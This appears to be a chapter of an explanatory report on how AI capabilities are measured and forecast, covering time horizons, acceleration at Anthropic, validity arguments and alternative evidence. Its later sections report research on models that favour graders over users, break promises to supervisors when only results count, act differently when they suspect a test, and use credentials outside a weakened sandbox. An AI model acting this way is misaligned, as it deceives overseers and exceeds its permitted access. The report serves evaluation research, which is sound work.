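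### When length is not what makes work hard

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates in the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. METR's curve would be nearly flat if fitted to these results. A model that passes 16 per cent of projects at every length has no 50 per cent horizon, because it does not succeed half the time at any length.

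OpenAI similarly noticed that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa, who reports the finding, does not know why it did not predict success.

In the freelance projects, the kind of work probably matters more than the number of hours. An agent that cannot judge whether a 3D model looks right will fail at a two-hour animation, just as it will at a forty-hour one. Time horizons also differ between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

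METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, so a forecaster could extrapolate the trend in each field separately. That would work in fields where a task's length predicts its difficulty. For the freelance projects, extrapolating the pass rate would be better, although improvements to the agents' set-up may explain part of its rise so far.

### The record of forecasts

People who extended the trend have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the longest 50 per cent horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The trend had continued at a faster rate, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

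*METR Time Horizons*, another forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Its argument concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A developer that devotes 1 per cent of its computing power to this training can increase it tenfold without buying more chips. Once it uses half, it can at most double the training before it needs new hardware. The reasoning is sound, but METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

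Marcus warns more generally that few exponential processes last. A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not weigh a trillion pounds by the time it goes to college. He is right, but this does not help a forecaster predict when growth in AI will stop. People know when babies stop growing because they have watched many of them grow up, whereas forecasters have only one history of AI to go by.

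The best overview of forecasts is *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, yet he predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

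This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI progress is about to stall, but it does not show that scores predict the effects AI will have. A school's mock exams may predict its pupils' final marks perfectly, even if neither set of marks predicts much about how the pupils will do at work. Similarly, someone could forecast every FrontierMath score correctly without knowing how mathematicians will use the models.

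Some of the forecasts Todd scored were about outcomes other than test scores. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. The superforecasters therefore underestimated revenue as well as scores. But to show that scores predict revenue, someone would have to forecast revenue from scores in advance and be more accurate than forecasters who ignored them. Rapidly growing investment might also have raised both.

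Sceptics have also made some accurate forecasts, particularly about consequences. In the article where he dismissed the panic, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8 per cent in July. Marcus could be roughly right about freelance work even though most forecasters underestimated test results, because a model that can complete long software tasks will not necessarily do well on animations and floor plans.

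Kwa explains why it is hard to infer practical effects from a horizon, even within software. The effects depend on how long people spend writing instructions for an agent, waiting for it and checking its work. Doubling the horizon does not double automation, because the failures that remain tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

Forecasts that reach several years ahead depend heavily on assumptions that researchers cannot yet test against data. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses a model in which each doubling of the time horizon can be easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa, changing that one setting can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

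### Equal steps on a score

Even a correct forecast of a score doesn't show how big the change is. For example, suppose three hypothetical models are released a year apart, each scoring ten points higher than the last on a capability index. Five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched its index. A firm has counted how many of its tasks are short enough to fall within each model's horizon.

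| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 100 | 110 | 120 | steady |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | faster each year |
| Share of the firm's tasks within the horizon | 80% | 95% | 100% | slower each year |

All three rows describe the same models, but progress seems to be accelerating in the middle row and levelling off in the last. Neither reading is mistaken, because nobody has shown that equal steps on any of these scales represent equal gains in capability.

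A sudden change of pace is a firmer finding because it depends less on the choice of scale. If an index rises by one point a month until October and by two points a month afterwards, the pace also doubles at that moment on any smooth rescaling of the index. But scores are noisy, so researchers have to average over many months, which makes the choice of scale matter again. If the index gains 12 points in one year and 24 in the next, an initial horizon of 1 hour grows to 5.3 hours and then to about 147 hours. Progress in the second year was twice as fast in index points and 33 times as fast in hours.

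OpenAI has proposed a scale that measures how well a model predicts unseen text after its initial training and before any later training, without using any test tasks. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this scale, although almost three years separate them. METR's horizons grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between the same two models. Mowshowitz's explanation is that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step.

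More recent OpenAI models have improved quickly on the text-prediction scale. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Without such predictions, even an accurately measured trend cannot be used to forecast what the models will be able to do.

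### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed

METR's investigation at Anthropic produced the most important claim of acceleration so far. Anthropic gave METR unusual access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, letting it study internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that progress has been roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

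This estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. An earlier figure, in Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grown at the old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, because they continue along a steeper line.

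The two readings, a one-off jump and a doubled rate of progress, would lead to different forecasts. Suppose the company used to gain 10 points a year. With either a one-off jump of 10 points or a doubled rate, it gains 20 points in the first year. By the end of the second year, it has gained 30 points if the jump was a one-off and 40 if the rate has doubled.

METR acknowledges that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

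The problem of units also affects a practical commitment. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. A result of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, cannot show which side of that threshold the company is on, and a different scale for "progress" could raise or lower the result.

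#### What caused the speed-up

METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, it would run at about 1.2 times that rate without AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. People answered the polls with little thought, and a faster programmer does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

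The main rival explanation is that Anthropic put more resources into its research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already developed, but it will slow down once it catches up.

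METR considered several explanations of this kind and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez says that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR saw internal records, which is a strong reason to take its view seriously, but outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

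The two explanations also overlap. A company that spends an extra $10 million on running research agents increases both its inputs and its use of AI, so an economist and an AI evaluator could each cite the resulting progress as evidence for their own explanation. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to estimate what the same money would have achieved if spent on people or ordinary experiments.

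Figures from OpenAI suggest a smaller change there. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's estimate for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ, so the gap between these rates does not measure acceleration as METR's figures do. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 16.4 points a year implies a doubling every 3.7 months, close to METR's 3.6, and the two sets of tests give similar rates of progress on tests.

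## How to evaluate advanced systems if the objections hold

Even if the critics are right that test scores exaggerate what AI systems can do at work, the systems are not necessarily less dangerous than they look. Useful work and harm often need different kinds of success, so a score that overstates how useful a system is can also understate how much harm it could do.

### The direction of error

Take a system that succeeds on 16 per cent of its attempts, which is about Claude Fable 5's automation rate on freelance projects. A client who commissions one animation will probably get a bad one. But someone who uses the system to break into computer networks can keep trying, and needs to get in only once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

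1 − 0.84¹⁰ = about 82.5 per cent

Now take a system that gets each step of a job right 90 per cent of the time. If the job has ten steps and all of them must go right, its chance of finishing is:

0.9¹⁰ = about 35 per cent

So a system that usually fails can be dangerous, while one that is usually right can be of little use for long jobs.

Real attempts are rarely independent. As METR found with GPT-5, a model may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others of similar length. If a system can always break into 16 of every 100 networks and never into the rest, ten attempts on one network are no better than one. But an attacker willing to accept any network can try ten different ones, and the chance of at least one success is again about 82.5 per cent.

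Some kinds of harm are more like the ten-step job. Sabotage that has to stay secret, for example, fails at the first conspicuous mistake. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, accordingly counts evidence that models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed as part of a case for their safety. Unreliability offers some protection against such harm, but that protection shrinks quickly as models improve. A model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of completing all ten.

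A fault in a test can therefore be minor for one purpose and serious for another. A wrong answer key, a poor scaffold or a tight budget makes a system look weaker than it is. A company that decides not to buy the system because of that result loses some savings, but a developer that releases it without safeguards for the same reason may have made a dangerous mistake.

One response is to take precautions unless the evidence rules out the danger. In 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had cybersecurity capabilities at the level its safety framework calls Critical. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed at that level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

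This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it can separate dangerous models from safe ones only if the tests can sometimes rule a danger out. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What each objection changes

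If benchmarks do not measure what they name, evaluators should report which tasks a system completed and under what conditions, and avoid labels such as "autonomy" unless they have evidence for them. The objection also matters in law. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If the benchmarks miss the risk, the classification creates a false sense of security. Even a narrow ability can be enough to cause harm, so showing that a test covers only one skill does not show that the system is safe.

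If correct answers do not show intelligence, evaluators have reason to expect failures on unfamiliar problems. They should vary the problems and test systems in settings that nobody prepared them for. But AI systems could pose risks even if they understand nothing. A network intrusion is harmful even if the system carried it out by recombining known techniques. A system that cannot judge when a task is beyond its abilities might do more damage than one that can.

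The embodiment argument is a reason to test robots in real homes and factories before making claims about physical work. It has little bearing on what a system can do through software, and it doesn't account for people who can carry out physical tasks on a model's advice. For this reason, Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern what people could do with a model's help.

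Doubts about trends affect how often models should be tested. Anthropic's policy requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with extra analysis when a much more capable model appears. In six months, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold if they doubled every seven months, but 3.2-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. Results from a few months earlier are therefore less reliable when the growth rate is uncertain.

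### From a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a method from educational testing for working out what a score can support. It treats validity as a property of an argument, which has this form:

measurement + assumptions → conclusion

An evaluator first states the conclusion precisely and lists the assumptions under which it would follow from the score. The evaluator then looks for evidence for and against each assumption and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Because one false assumption can be enough to invalidate the argument, evaluators should focus mostly on the weakest assumption.

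The method is particularly useful for claims that something is impossible. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used 160 statistical models to predict outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that these scores would show that such outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the surveys had covered the relevant facts. Similarly, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is good evidence that a system lacks that ability only if the evaluators gave the system suitable tools, enough time and repeated attempts.

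#### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

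The new rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

An average score cannot show that models can replace the whole research staff, because models would have to do every kind of work the staff does. If there is one important kind they cannot do, the claim is false. The case for acceleration needs a longer argument, and METR's investigation provides evidence for several of the steps.

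| Step in the argument | Assumption | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| From test scores to the speed of progress on Anthropic's index | The tests are accurate and numerous enough | The estimate of 1.9 times could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| From the index to capability in general | Tasks that are easy to check represent other work | Models do worse on tasks that need judgement |
| From recent progress to a doubled rate | The earlier period is a fair baseline | It may have been unusually slow |
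| From a doubled rate to automation as a cause | Extra staff, spending and computing power do not explain it | Economists think that inputs explain much of it |
| From automation to greater acceleration | Better models will speed up the remaining research | The remaining research may be the hardest to automate |
| From the threshold to safeguards | The safeguards reduce risk enough to justify their cost | Capability tests do not measure this |

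Under the policy, some steps need more evidence than others. Automation need only be a plausible cause of the doubling, and METR's uncertain guess that it accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration easily meets that standard. The argument about causes therefore matters less to this threshold than the doubts about the baseline and about work that is hard to check.

In the policy's example of a doubled rate, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If Anthropic's index rises in proportion to the logarithm of this gain, METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to a 65-fold gain, and its interval runs from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

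*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report's conclusion was about a single model, while the declaration was about where the company's research is going.

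In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not be confident of the conclusion about the model a few days after METR had estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration. METR's figure concerns a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. METR had similar doubts about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

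Acting on expectations is sensible if introducing safeguards too late is worse than introducing them too early. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

### Making the tests better

Bean and colleagues followed their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the people who make a test should do |
|---|---|
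| Define the phenomenon | Say what it includes and leaves out, and measure its parts separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether other demands, such as a strict answer format, affect the score |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Sample from a defined range of tasks, and include reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed, and compare scores on the old and new versions |
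| Prepare for contamination | Keep some tasks secret, and look for copies in common training data |
| Compare models statistically | Justify the number of tasks, and report the uncertainty in every main score |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from a lack of the ability or from something else |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the tasks and the scoring rule suit the definition |

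Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Solving them takes reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer does not show which skill a model lacks. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but other developers may not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as "3 × 17 + 4", which the scoring software works out, so that a slip in multiplication does not count as a failure of reasoning.

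Error analysis is especially valuable in tests of dangerous abilities. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which repeated trials showed that a model's best results came from answers it rarely produced. The model could do the tasks but was unlikely to on any one attempt, and that low rate would be less reassuring to a security team than to an employer.

Safety evaluators should test a system on representative tasks, but they should also search for the tasks it does best. An average over a fair sample of all software could hide the few programs that the system can break into.

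### When the system can tell what the grader wants

The eight recommendations assume that a system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but training may make this assumption false. Developers reward a model for answers that a grader, often another program, approves. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

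Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

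grader gap = how often the style appears when the grader favours it − how often it appears when the grader opposes it

A model that ignored the grader and followed its users would have a negative gap. The researchers needed two copies because reading about a style might make any model use it more often. They changed the models' beliefs through training because a model might treat a statement in its instructions about the grader as a trick.

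The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either of them and an invented European regulation, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. Training had apparently made the models more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to any authority.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports the results of an honesty test in which a model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

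| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

An honesty test whose grader obviously rewards honesty would rank the late version above the early one. But the late version is much less honest in a setting where only results appear to count. The test would rank the two versions in the wrong order for that setting, and adding more similar questions would not correct it.

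These were unfinished models, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. The method passed a useful check in which the researchers applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. However, some models recognised a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

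A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also put models in more than 1,800 situations inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

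This may be a real improvement in behaviour, or Mythos 5.2 may have recognised more of the situations as tests. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, records of its own staff's use of the models, outside testers and studies of the models' internal workings. Records of ordinary use are especially helpful because they contain no artificial situation that a model might recognise.

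### Evidence from outside the benchmark

Evaluators can also use several kinds of evidence other than standard test scores, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | Thousands of dollars per run | Problems with a numerical goal | Leaves out people working with AI |
| Hand-graded real work | Hours of expert time per task | Whatever the employer does | Few tasks, and graders' own preferences |
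| Controlled trials | Months, with many participants | Effects on the people in the trial | Results may be out of date on publication |
| Incident records | Low once monitoring exists | Real use on a large scale | Misses whatever nobody notices |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Months of expert time | Unreleased models and internal data | Depends on the company's cooperation |

In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a 1 per cent gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Suppose an agent achieves that gain for $1,000 and then finds nothing more. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets,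 but a person would match it at $2,500, so that is its expenditure horizon.

In METR's runs, the horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest. The agents tried shortcuts that would have been useless in practice, such as switching off parts of the training just before the end.

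An agent with a horizon of $3,300 cannot simply repeat its success, because a second run tends to find the same easy improvements. This also reconciles the result with Redwood Research's estimate that models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what people would cost. Agents can do work within their reach very cheaply and still fall behind people when the easy improvements run out. If they stopped falling behind, the two cost curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would no longer exist. METR notes that if this happened across all of AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. METR has not published results for the models released since Opus 4.8, and those models may do much better.

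The expenditure horizon is a poor measure of how much AI helps a researcher who works with it. A controlled trial could measure that help directly, but METR considers an accurate one very difficult to run. The substitutes for such a trial produce very different results. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in its own survey, while Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code that its staff added. Grading work by hand, as Epoch AI did in a trial on its own tasks, shows whether the output is usable, but not how much faster the staff become.

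Incident records cover far more use than any trial, but an empty record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a company checks 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 3,000 incidents in a million sessions. The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every incident, which is doubtful if a model is good at producing work that looks right.

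Evaluators inside a laboratory can examine the company's records and unreleased models themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies can redact confidential information, and OpenAI can also request delays.

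METR's review of Anthropic's July models shows that such evaluators can disagree with their hosts in public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers therefore know which findings depend heavily on evidence they cannot check.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that the company judges to have crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits information that matters to the overall assessment. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Otherwise, the requirement depends on Anthropic's own judgment of each model, the kind of judgment that METR and Mowshowitz have questioned.
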